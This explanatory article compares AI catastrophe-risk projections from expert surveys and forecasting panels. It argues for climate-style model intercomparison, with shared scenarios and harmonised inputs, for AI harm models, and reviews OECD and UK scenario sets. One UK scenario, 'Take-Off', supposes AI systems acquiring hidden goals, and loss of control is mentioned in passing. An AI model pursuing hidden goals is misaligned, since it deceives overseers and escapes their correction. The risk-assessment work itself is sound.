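# Comparing AI risk projections across modelling groups and attributing harm to compute, data and deployment

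## What is projected, and what drives it

AI risk projections are estimates of how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become, and how much harm they could do, if certain assumptions hold. Research groups produce them by extrapolating trends in computing, modelling an attack or accident step by step, and surveying experts. Some of the demand for projections comes from law. Under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced systems are expected to assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rules largely leave the method open. Groups have chosen different methods, and their numbers can look very inconsistent.

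### Two numbers for catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts for a team based at MIT and the University of Queensland. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% by late 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a much lower figure for a longer period. LEAP, the institute's standing panel of AI experts, put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050.

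The projections are hard to compare mostly because they define "catastrophe" differently. The MIT study by Saeri and colleagues counted any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The LEAP question, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), counts only an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, within five years. An AI-enabled cyberattack that killed nobody and caused 150 billion dollars in losses would be a catastrophe in the MIT study but fall far below LEAP's threshold. (For scale, victims reported nearly 21 billion dollars in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025.) Retellings can easily obscure these definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have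 the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned the alternative of financial loss only further down.

| Source | Outcome | By | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, or over 100 billion dollars lost, or comparable intangible harm | late 2030 | No additional AI-specific mitigation | 21.5% (mean) |
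| Saeri and colleagues | Same | late 2030 | Pragmatic mitigation | 12% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 | None stated | 0.3% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 2030 / 2050 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% / 1% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 2030 / 2050 | Rapid AI progress | 1% / 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage | 2050 | None stated | 62% (median) |

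Comparing the two projections at the same date widens the gap from a factor of about eleven to about seventy, because LEAP's figure for 2030 is 0.3%. Changing the outcome closes most of that gap. When the institute asked the LEAP experts about an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, their median answer was 62% by 2050. They also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is not far from the MIT panel's 21.5%. This calculation is rough, because a product of two medians is not itself a median, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Still, the two panels' figures are similar in size once the LEAP question includes costly events that leave most people alive.

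The projections also assume different conditions. The 21.5% figure is for a world in which companies and governments carry on as they are and add no further mitigation aimed at AI. With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation, it falls to 12%. LEAP varied the pace of AI progress rather than mitigation. In its slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The 2050 figure is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the 2030 figure is more than twelve times as high. No row in the table fixes both policy and pace, so rows from the two panels are not directly comparable. Means and medians can also diverge, because a few very worried respondents can raise a mean without changing the median.

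Some real disagreement presumably remains. LEAP's forecasters differed, for instance, over whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of when AI will do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It concludes that differing definitions explain only part of the spread in answers, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap between 21.5% and 2% reflects real disagreement.

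### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock required a usable forecast to have an objective measure and a deadline. A bare "P(doom)", someone's probability that AI ends in disaster, often has neither. The MIT and LEAP numbers have both but are still hard to compare, which suggests that forecasters also need to state what else they assume about the world.

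A projection, such as LEAP's 5% by 2050 under rapid progress, is the result that a model or panel gives if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. A forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, whichever assumptions turn out to be true, such as LEAP's 2% by 2050. A scenario is a description of the future that a projection is conditional on, including assumptions about what drives it.

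Getting from projections to a forecast takes a probability for each scenario. If $H$ is the harmful outcome and the scenarios $s$ cover every possibility without overlap, then

$$P(H)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(H\mid s).$$

If slow and rapid progress were the only two scenarios, and the panel's figures were one person's beliefs (neither is strictly right), an overall risk of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The 2030 figures would imply about 24%. Someone who accepted all of LEAP's conditional figures but gave rapid progress a 50% chance would put the 2050 risk at 3%. That person would agree with the panel about how dangerous advanced AI is but expect it sooner.

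A driver is a quantity that affects the outcome when it changes. Attribution means assigning parts of a change in an outcome to changes in its drivers, which is different from assigning blame. The experts in the MIT study gave most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and comparatively little to the companies that supply computing infrastructure. That view would be consistent with a finding that growth in computing power accounts for half of some harm.

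### From compute to harm

Training compute, data and algorithms drive what an AI system can do. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, images, code and human feedback. Algorithms are the methods used to train and run the model, and algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute they need to reach a given level of performance. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers still gain from larger initial training runs, but more of the improvement now comes from techniques they apply afterwards. One of these is to let a model spend more inference compute, the computation it uses each time it runs, on intermediate steps before it answers.

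The same report treats the pace of AI progress to 2030 as uncertain. Shortages of data or energy could slow or stall progress, current rates could continue, or AI systems could speed up AI research. In the last case, more capable systems would help produce better algorithms, which would in turn increase capability, so algorithmic progress would not be an independent driver.

Capability alone does no damage. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk, as distinct from risks, because harm also depends on who uses a system, against which targets, and how well those targets defend themselves. Two more quantities therefore enter. Deployment scale is how many people and systems use AI, how often, and with what access to tools and data. Defences are whatever prevents or limits the damage, from a developer's safeguards to a hospital's patched software. With $K$ for compute, $D$ for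 data, $A$ for algorithms, $C$ for capability, $S$ for deployment scale and $B$ for defences, the chain is

$$C=f(K,D,A),\qquad H=g(C,S,B),$$

where $H$ now stands for the amount of harm.

Deployment can change while capability stays the same. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from Anthropic. This reduced the number of people who could use the models but didn't change what the models could do. Adoption also varies widely by place. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users, and that more than half the population used AI in some countries but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

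Experts expect a long delay between AI becoming capable of all human tasks and its full deployment in the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as capability, was 2116. These forecasts are now old, and different framings of the same definition moved answers by ten to fifteen years, but the 69-year gap is too large for wording alone to explain.

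More chips let a company train a stronger model and run more copies for more users, so a rise in compute can increase harm through both $C$ and $S$. Anyone who wants to attribute a share of the total harm to compute has to decide which of these effects to count.

### Who makes the projections

Published projections come in three kinds, which cover different parts of the chain. Research organisations and independent forecasters model AI progress from trends in chips, investment and training compute, and project a date, or a spread of dates, at which AI reaches a defined capability. Groups such as SaferAI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity model harm pathways by breaking an attack into steps, and estimate expected annual damage or the probability of crossing a harm threshold. Survey teams and forecasting institutes ask many experts for probabilities or dates and publish the mean or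 median.

A progress model usually forecasts no further than capability. A pathway model uses capability to estimate uplift, the harm or chance of success that AI adds to what would happen without it. Experts answering a survey judge every step from chips to casualties mentally, so their final estimate doesn't show the steps. The Forecasting Research Institute has recently added a variant in which language models make the judgments. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook pools forecasts from a set of models, called an ensemble. Harford reports that this ensemble puts the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

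Projections expressed as a date, an annual sum of money and a probability cannot directly contradict one another. A progress model that predicts human-level AI in 2030 is compatible with both LEAP's 1% and the MIT panel's 21.5%, because it does not cover deployment or defences. LEAP's rapid scenario assumes the pace of AI progress that progress models are built to predict.

### Differences between groups and changes in harm

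We write $Y_m(s,t)$ for the harm that a model or panel $m$ projects in scenario $s$ at date $t$. We can change $m$ while holding $s$ and $t$ fixed to ask why two groups get different answers, or change $s$ or $t$ while holding $m$ fixed to ask which drivers account for the change in projected harm. Evidence on one of these questions often doesn't help answer the other.

LEAP's median expert projects that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 will be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The same people gave both figures, so the extra $24 billion reflects the change in scenario rather than disagreement among forecasters. Attribution would try to divide that amount among compute, data, algorithms and deployment. LEAP's answers do not allow this, because the scenarios describe AI as weaker or stronger overall without specifying how much computing or adoption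 lies behind the difference.

Observed changes over time are also hard to attribute to AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from 10.3 billion dollars in 2022 to nearly 21 billion in 2025, but the totals alone do not show how much AI contributed to the increase. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution. They also expect data on attacks without AI to become scarcer as more attackers use it, which would remove the baseline for measuring uplift.

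The share of harm that an analyst assigns to each driver depends on the analyst's model, so groups with different versions of $g$ can divide the same increase in harm differently. Attribution for AI would be more reliable if somebody had already compared the models.

Climate scientists make such comparisons through model intercomparison projects. Henn (2026), in *Introducing AIMIP*, describes these as standardised experiments that every participating model must run, with common outputs for evaluation. AIMIP itself compares AI models of the climate. No standing project of this kind appears to exist for AI risk as of October 2026. Sarma and colleagues list independent validation of influential models among the things the field lacks, and ask for scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling. Jackson and colleagues add that comparing outputs is itself a research problem when groups model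 the same AI risk with different structures, such as a fault tree and a network of conditional probabilities. A shared protocol would have to solve that problem.

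## The case for shared scenarios and harmonised inputs

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among the 22 experts at their workshop that the field should keep several AI risk models and compare their results rather than merge them into one. Different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is accurate close to the threshold, while somebody choosing between safeguards needs a model of how each safeguard interrupts an attack. Also, nobody yet knows which model structure is right. Similar estimates from models built on different assumptions increase confidence in the result, and when estimates diverge, comparing the models can show which assumptions matter most.

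Models can produce very different damage estimates and still rank measures in the same order. Suppose one model estimates the annual damage from AI-enabled fraud at 5 billion dollars and another at 50 billion, but in both, delaying large bank transfers prevents more damage than restricting voice-cloning tools. A government with money for one measure could choose on that basis. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. But the government would still need to know whether the damage is nearer 5 billion or 50 billion to decide whether either measure is worth its cost.

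Sarma and colleagues call for independent validation of models of AI progress, in which testers would attack the models' core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. They add that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. The same need exists for models of harm, although Sarma and colleagues don't discuss those here.

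Published projections can't meet that need, because each group chooses both its own model and its own scenario. If group 1 publishes $Y_1(s_1)$ and group 2 publishes $Y_2(s_2)$, then

$$Y_1(s_1)-Y_2(s_2)=\underbrace{[Y_1(s_1)-Y_2(s_1)]}_{\text{different models}}+\underbrace{[Y_2(s_1)-Y_2(s_2)]}_{\text{different scenarios}}.$$

A reader sees only the total on the left. When both groups run scenario $s_1$, the second bracket is zero and the remaining difference comes entirely from the models. This is the main argument for shared scenarios, and it holds even if every model is inaccurate.

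### How a model intercomparison works

Climate scientists have a well-developed version of this procedure. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase, organises experiments that modelling centres around the world run on their own climate models. One branch, ScenarioMIP, supplies the future scenarios that the models simulate. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current protocol, which links two kinds of model. Integrated assessment models simulate the economy, energy use and land use, and calculate the resulting emissions. Earth system models then use those emissions to simulate the climate.

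Groups that build integrated assessment models also compare them with one another. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) describes how they do this and proposes opening the process to more teams.

Organisers begin with a question, which determines what kind of model can take part. Fujimori and colleagues propose that organisers send a central body a short statement of the study's purpose, its scenarios and the minimum features a model must have. For example, a model that projects only when human-level AI will arrive couldn't take part in a study of how much AI-enabled cyberattacks will cost in 2030 at a given level of capability and access.

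The organisers then write a protocol that sets out what every group should run and report. ScenarioMIP's steering committee began work on its protocol at a meeting in Reading in June 2023, presented first ideas in two webinars, and took comments from an advisory group of about 80 people, an open review and the journal's public review. Fujimori and colleagues favour publishing protocols before anyone runs a model, so that modelling teams can ask for changes that would let them join, and outsiders can criticise the design.

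ScenarioMIP's protocol has seven scenarios. In the High scenario, governments roll back climate policy and emissions rise as far as the designers consider plausible. In the Medium scenario, current policies continue. The Very Low scenario keeps warming as close to 1.5°C as the designers think feasible. The other four lie between these or change course partway. The names refer to emissions because the Earth system models calculate the warming.

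All seven scenarios leave out the damage that climate change does to society. Other researchers use the climate results to estimate that damage, so including it in the scenarios would count it twice. An AI protocol would need a similar rule. If a deployment scenario assumed that governments restrict AI after a major attack, and a harm model then added a government response to the same attack, the projection would count the restriction twice.

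To turn the scenarios into numbers, the integrated assessment groups mostly drew on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), a set of storylines about population, economic growth, technology and politics. Several teams could quantify the same scenario, and the organisers selected one version, called the marker, to pass on to the Earth system models. They also harmonised emissions to the same historical data for 2023. A simple way to harmonise a series $x_m(t)$ from model $m$ is to shift it:

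$$x'_m(t)=x_m(t)+b(t)\,[x_{\text{obs}}(2023)-x_m(2023)].$$

The factor $b(t)$ equals 1 in 2023 and can fall to zero later, so the series starts at the observed value and gradually returns to the model's own path.

Starting values matter even more for quantities that grow as fast as AI compute. Suppose two groups both expect the compute used in the largest training run to grow fourfold each year, but one starts from an estimate twice as high. Their projections will reach any given level of compute six months apart, even though both groups expect the same growth rate.

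The protocol also fixes the output variables, with their units and dates. For AI, this would remove much of the confusion over the word "catastrophe". It could also make results from the harm-pathway methods of SaferAI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity comparable. Under a shared protocol, both groups could report the probability that damage exceeds 10 billion dollars in a year, which SaferAI can calculate from its distribution of annual damage.

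Each group then runs its own model. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage at least five runs of every scenario from different initial conditions, because the climate varies by chance even when emissions are the same. Harm from AI would also vary by chance. Two years with identical attackers and defences could have very different losses if a rare attack succeeded in only one of them.

Some projects check submitted results in three ways, according to Fujimori and colleagues. The results must match historical records, be feasible in the near term (nobody can build a large fleet of unplanned nuclear plants in two years), and have parts that add up to their totals. Projects could apply all three checks to AI risk models, though the historical check would be weak. Participants in the AI workshop warned that damage estimates vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a model against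 past losses.

Finally, the results go into a shared database, which becomes public after the organisers publish their paper. These databases have considerable influence. Intercomparison projects supplied 937 of the 1,336 scenarios collected for the last major report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### Reading the spread of results

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, introduced a widely used way to read such a database. They split the spread of climate projections into differences between scenarios, differences between models, and chance variation. Let $Y_{msr}$ be the result of run $r$ of model $m$ in scenario $s$, and let a bar mean an average over whatever index is missing. If every model runs every scenario equally often, the total variance is exactly

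$$V=\operatorname{Var}_s(\bar Y_{s})+\operatorname{mean}_s\!\big[\operatorname{Var}_m(\bar Y_{ms})\big]+\operatorname{mean}_{m,s}\!\big[\operatorname{Var}_r(Y_{msr})\big].$$

Suppose that model A projects annual cybercrime losses of 40 billion dollars under slow AI progress and 60 billion under rapid progress, and that model B projects 50 billion and 110 billion. The scenario averages are 45 and 85 billion, so the variance between scenarios is 400. The models differ by 10 billion in the slow scenario and 50 billion in the rapid one, so the variance between models averages 325. If we ignore chance, the total variance is 725, of which scenarios account for 55% and models for 45%. Most of the model variance comes from the rapid scenario, so researchers trying to narrow the range would first examine why losses in model B respond so strongly to faster progress.

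Hawkins and Sutton found that most of the uncertainty in climate projections comes from chance and model differences over the next decade or two, and from scenario and model differences over many decades. Scenarios matter more later because emission paths need time to diverge and to affect temperature. AI scenarios may diverge faster. The LEAP panel's median projections of cybercrime losses under slow and rapid progress are far apart by 2031. Since those figures come from one panel, they don't measure the uncertainty due to model differences.

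These percentages also depend on which scenarios the organisers chose. If ScenarioMIP dropped its High and Very Low scenarios, the share attributed to scenarios would fall, even though nobody had learned anything new about future emissions. The formula gives every scenario equal weight, but ScenarioMIP's designers decline to assign probabilities because they say this requires subjective judgements that the research community does not widely share.

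To combine models within a scenario, Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging. If model $k$ gives the outcome $y$ a probability distribution $p_k(y)$, the combined distribution is

$$p(y)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y),\qquad w_k=\frac{\pi_k\prod_i p_k(y_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\prod_i p_j(y_i)}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the starting weight of model $k$, and the product measures how well the model predicted each past outcome $y_i$. This method has given reliable probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw set of forecasts in weather forecasting, but weather forecasters get new outcomes every day.

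For rare events, a model's track record barely changes its weight. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one assigns an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year while the other assigns it 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the first model's weight from 50% to only about 52%. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to test calibration against, so for now the weights would be little more than the analyst's opinion of each model. An analyst could instead score the models on recurring outcomes, such as annual fraud losses. A good score would justify more trust in a model's fraud projections, but success at predicting frequent, moderate losses is weak evidence that it can predict pandemics or loss of control.

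### The COVID-19 hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub used shared scenarios for a problem that, like AI, changed within months. From December 2020 it asked several modelling teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. A typical round combined two levels of one driver with two levels of another, such as high and low vaccine uptake, each with and without a new variant. Each team ran all four combinations.

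Scoring these projections was difficult because no scenario ever came true exactly. If $s$ is the assumed scenario and $s^*$ is what really happened to the drivers, then the error of model $m$ is

$$Y_{\text{obs}}-Y_m(s)=\underbrace{[Y_{\text{obs}}-Y_m(s^*)]}_{\text{model failure}}+\underbrace{[Y_m(s^*)-Y_m(s)]}_{\text{failed assumptions}}.$$

Errors in the inputs can make a model with the right structure project badly, or can cancel a bad model's structural errors and make it look good.

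Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*, separated errors in the scenario assumptions from errors in the models by checking how long each scenario's assumptions stayed close to reality. The assumptions held for 22 weeks on average, until an unforeseen variant invalidated them. During that time, an ensemble that kept the differences between models was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its stated ranges contained the real outcome about as often as they should.

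This is probably the most useful precedent for AI risk. A scenario that assumed steady growth in foreign users of the most capable models would have been wrong in June 2026, when a US directive suspended their access to two of Anthropic's models. If modellers hadn't written that assumption down, a low count of AI-enabled attacks that summer would look like evidence against the harm model. The hub's success doesn't show that an ensemble of AI risk models would be equally reliable, because epidemiologists had weekly data on the outcome and long experience with how infections spread.

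### AI in the climate scenarios

Climate modellers have begun to include AI in this procedure as an influence on emissions. In *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) wrote that the SSPs need to integrate AI better. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), they argued that AI could affect every driver in the pathways and quickly make the scenarios obsolete. In *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, Luers, Koomey and colleagues also called for scenarios of AI's effect on the climate.

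Fan, Wilson and colleagues gave a partial answer in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, which used historical evidence from 62 countries to project the spread of digital technology within the existing storylines. Their *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* then projected the long-term energy demand of data centres, for which few studies cover more than five years. Projections calibrated to the past will miss any effect of AI that has no historical counterpart.

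Several 2026 studies model AI's effect on emissions with complete climate-economy models. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) extended DICE, a compact model of the world economy and climate. They added an AI sector with carbon-intensive capital that speeds up productivity growth and automation, and AI applications that reduce emissions and climate damage. In one scenario AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in the other it resembles a new industrial revolution, with income per person growing by 4.1% a year in 2100. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026) draws on interviews, workshops and surveys with 17 experts and runs four scenarios to 2040. In its "AI Race" scenario, AI's electricity use in 2040 equals 26.9% of the world's total in 2024, against 3.2% in "AI Flop". In *The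 Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) weigh AI's emissions against the reductions it may enable. Sterman and colleagues have since built the framework into the climate simulator En-ROADS, and MIT Sloan (2026) published the warming figures.

| Study | Model | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | DICE, weak climate policy | Modest effect on growth | Annual emissions in 2100 rise from 61.8 to 76.2 billion tonnes of CO₂; 0.1°C more warming |
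| Ye and colleagues | DICE, weak climate policy | New industrial revolution | Annual emissions in 2100 rise from 61.8 to 111.1 billion tonnes; 0.8°C more warming |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | TIAM | Four scenarios of AI growth and policy | Cumulative CO₂ to 2040 between 1.4% below and 11% above a baseline without AI |
| Sterman and Turliuk | En-ROADS | AI raises gross world product by 25% | Warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C |

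All three find that AI could raise emissions substantially. But like AI risk projections, they cover different periods, report different quantities and assume different amounts of economic growth, so nobody can tell how far the models disagree.

Two studies point to different conclusions about whether data centres are the main emissions problem, which matters for policy. In the industrial-revolution scenario of Ye and colleagues, emissions from computing add 40.4 billion tonnes a year by 2100, and the wider economic effects of AI add 21.2 billion. *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* (2026), which runs to 2050, finds that digital and AI applications in transport and buildings carry about five times the emission risk of data centres and other infrastructure. The results could differ because of the model, the date, the growth assumption or what each study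 counts as computing. A common scenario with common output categories would narrow down the cause.

*Digitalisation and AI impacts* also finds that uncertainty about digitalisation affects energy demand and emissions about as much as all the demographic, economic and technological uncertainty in existing climate pathways. If that is right, a set of scenarios can appear to cover a wide range of outcomes and still omit a source of uncertainty about as large as all those it includes.

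### Borrowed agreement

Critics of ensembles can fairly object that agreement between models means little if the models share code or data. Several European climate models, for example, contain the same ocean model. If $N$ models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

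independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further models can raise that above two.

AI risk modelling is especially prone to this problem because the field is small. The lead developers of the two main proposed methods, Malcolm Murray and Krystal Jackson, wrote the workshop paper together. Groups that estimate capability from the same few benchmarks will also share the errors in those benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's ensemble of language models has a similar weakness, because the models have probably learned from much of the same text.

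Some proposed improvements would make matters worse. Jackson and colleagues suggest that groups could reuse standard components, such as a common list of attackers' steps. This would make differences between models easier to trace, but every shared component makes agreement between them less informative.

A protocol can deal with part of the problem by requiring each group to declare the code, data and experts it shares with others. Analysts could then give each family of related models a single weight and check whether a result survives when they leave a family out. They still couldn't detect an unnoticed assumption that every group shares. Disagreement between models is easier to trust than agreement, because when models share most of their parts and still produce different results, the difference must come from the parts they don't share.

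Common inputs can also make the future look more certain than it is. In earlier rounds of ScenarioMIP, the organisers gave Earth system models a fixed path for CO₂ concentration. The real concentration depends on how much carbon forests and oceans absorb as the climate warms, so fixing it removed the uncertainty about that absorption from the results. For CMIP7, most models will receive emissions and calculate the concentration themselves, and Van Vuuren and colleagues expect a wider range as a consequence. An AI comparison that gave every harm model the same path for AI capability would similarly leave out the uncertainty about how fast capability grows.

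The remedy is to run each model twice, once on its own inputs and once on the common ones. ScenarioMIP asks groups that use emissions to repeat the Medium scenario with fixed concentrations, which isolates the effect of the carbon cycle. AI groups could do something similar, much as researchers can exchange inputs between two models of AI progress. Published projections do not show how common inputs would change the spread of estimates. If the estimates move closer together, differences in inputs caused part of the spread. They could also move apart, because a modeller whose model tends to give high losses may have chosen cautious inputs to compensate, and the common inputs would remove that correction.

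### Who decides what is plausible

Somebody has to choose the scenarios, and Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement. That judgement can also change. Critics called SSP5-8.5, the highest emission scenario of the previous round, unrealistic, and the current protocol treats it as implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly than in the scenario. By then, researchers had used the previous round's scenarios in many studies of climate damage.

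A fairly small group of specialists makes these judgements. Fujimori and colleagues report that European projects and models dominated the scenarios in the last IPCC assessment, and acknowledge a risk of bias because modellers' values and backgrounds influence their assumptions. Five of the fourteen people who signed their proposal for a more open system also signed the ScenarioMIP protocol, which isn't improper but shows how small the group is.

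Choosing scenarios would be harder still for AI, because the plausible range is a main subject of dispute. Some researchers expect AI systems to speed up AI research dramatically within a few years, and others think this very unlikely. A protocol that left out this possibility could produce close agreement about a future that many researchers don't expect. The best available approach is to include scenarios at both ends of the range, as ScenarioMIP does, and to state that they carry no probabilities. An open call for additional scenarios would also help, but Fujimori and colleagues warn that openness takes a lot of staff time, especially for quality control, and the AI workshop's participants already considered their field under-resourced.

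Speed may be the biggest practical obstacle. In the previous round of CMIP, getting from the first emission scenarios to the final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, by which time the first five years of the projections had already passed. An AI comparison on that timetable would be useless. But much of the delay came from a long chain of data preparation and very large climate models, and AI risk models need much less computing. Fujimori and colleagues point out that integrated assessment models, which also need far less computing than Earth system models, can be used to respond quickly to political events. The COVID-19 hub ran new rounds as the pandemic changed. An AI project could save further time by adapting the scenario sets that the OECD and the UK government have already published.

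## The case for pooling expert judgement on common scenarios

Few groups have a model that covers every step from compute to harm. An organiser would struggle to find ten comparable models of AI-enabled harm in 2030, but could easily find ten people willing to forecast it. If everyone receives the same scenario, definition of harm and date, their forecasts can take the place of model outputs in an intercomparison. In the notation used earlier, $m$ then stands for a person, and the spread of $Y_m(s,t)$ across people measures how much they disagree on the same question.

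Forecasters in a survey can also consider outcomes that no current model covers, such as whether a democracy will become authoritarian, and they can explain their answers in writing. Surveys are quick too. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, completed its ninth survey in just over three weeks, whereas the last round of climate model comparisons took about five years.

However, nobody can inspect the steps behind a forecaster's answer. A forecaster who answers 5% may have combined ten careful estimates or picked a number that felt right, and forecasters have had few chances to prove their accuracy on AI harm. People who read the same papers also make similar mistakes. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors would make 300 forecasters about as informative as ten independent ones, by the formula given earlier for correlated models. Pooled judgement is still a reasonable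 substitute while the models are immature, but a panel's size alone is not a good reason to trust it.

### Scenarios from the OECD and the UK government

Two governmental bodies have published scenarios that such a panel could use. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In Progress Stalls, AI systems stay roughly as capable as they were in 2025. They quickly do tasks that take people hours, but need a lot of supervision. In Progress Slows, AI systems are useful assistants that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Progress Continues, AI can do many professional digital tasks that would take a person a month. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, although robots still mostly lag behind.

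To make these descriptions more precise, Hobbs and colleagues rate AI in each scenario on nine scales, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. A score of 5 means human-level performance, and the leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. They also describe eight variants, including Forgetful AI, in which progress continues but memory remains weak. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios.

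The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues uses the same range of trajectories to 2030, and members of its writing team contributed to the OECD paper. Since 29 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated advisers to the report, many governments have already seen these scenarios. If a comparison used them too, policymakers wouldn't have to learn a new set.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers the UK government five scenarios. For the first edition, the office worked with more than 70 experts and set each of five uncertainties to one of two extremes, which gives $2^5=32$ combinations. It removed the incoherent combinations, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition treats job losses separately from adoption, so it has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier,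 AI progress slows; in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it continues; and in Take-Off, it accelerates and AI systems acquire hidden goals.

| | OECD | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Recent growth could continue to 2030, but the scenario definitions set no path | Shortages slow progress in Slow Burn and Open Frontier |
| Data | Datasets can probably keep growing, partly with AI-generated material; no path set | Scarce data on specialised work also slows progress in Slow Burn |
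| Capability | Nine scales per scenario | One scale and a written description |
| Adoption | Continues even if progress stalls; otherwise mostly open | Its own scale and a written description |
| Malfunction and misuse | Not part of the scenario definitions | A "security" scale |
| Likelihood | None assigned | None assigned |

Neither set gives a modeller the input series that a climate scenario provides. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that developers could probably sustain current growth until 2030. That would allow training runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But the OECD's scenarios don't specify how much of this growth takes place. Progress could stall because enormous training runs had stopped improving the models, or because investors refused to pay for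 such runs. The number of chips available for running AI systems would be very different in these two cases, and the amount of harm might be too.

The UK scenarios give more detail about causes. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because compute and data are limited and current methods have weaknesses. In Open Frontier, it slows because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Both end with the lowest capability score, but Open Frontier has much wider access to advanced models, more adoption and more misuse. A panel that forecast harm in both scenarios could compare different levels of deployment at the same level of capability, which isn't possible with the OECD's set or LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios.

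The UK scenarios also state part of what forecasters would be asked to estimate. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where defenders generally keep pace with attackers, and 2 in Open Frontier, where they generally don't. A forecaster asked about cyberattack losses in Open Frontier would largely repeat what the scenario had already stated. To use the pair in a study of harm, an organiser would have to delete the security descriptions and let forecasters judge how wider access affects attacks. The UK authors also warn that they generally assume higher capability leads to higher adoption. That is plausible, but it rules out futures in which very capable AI reaches few users.

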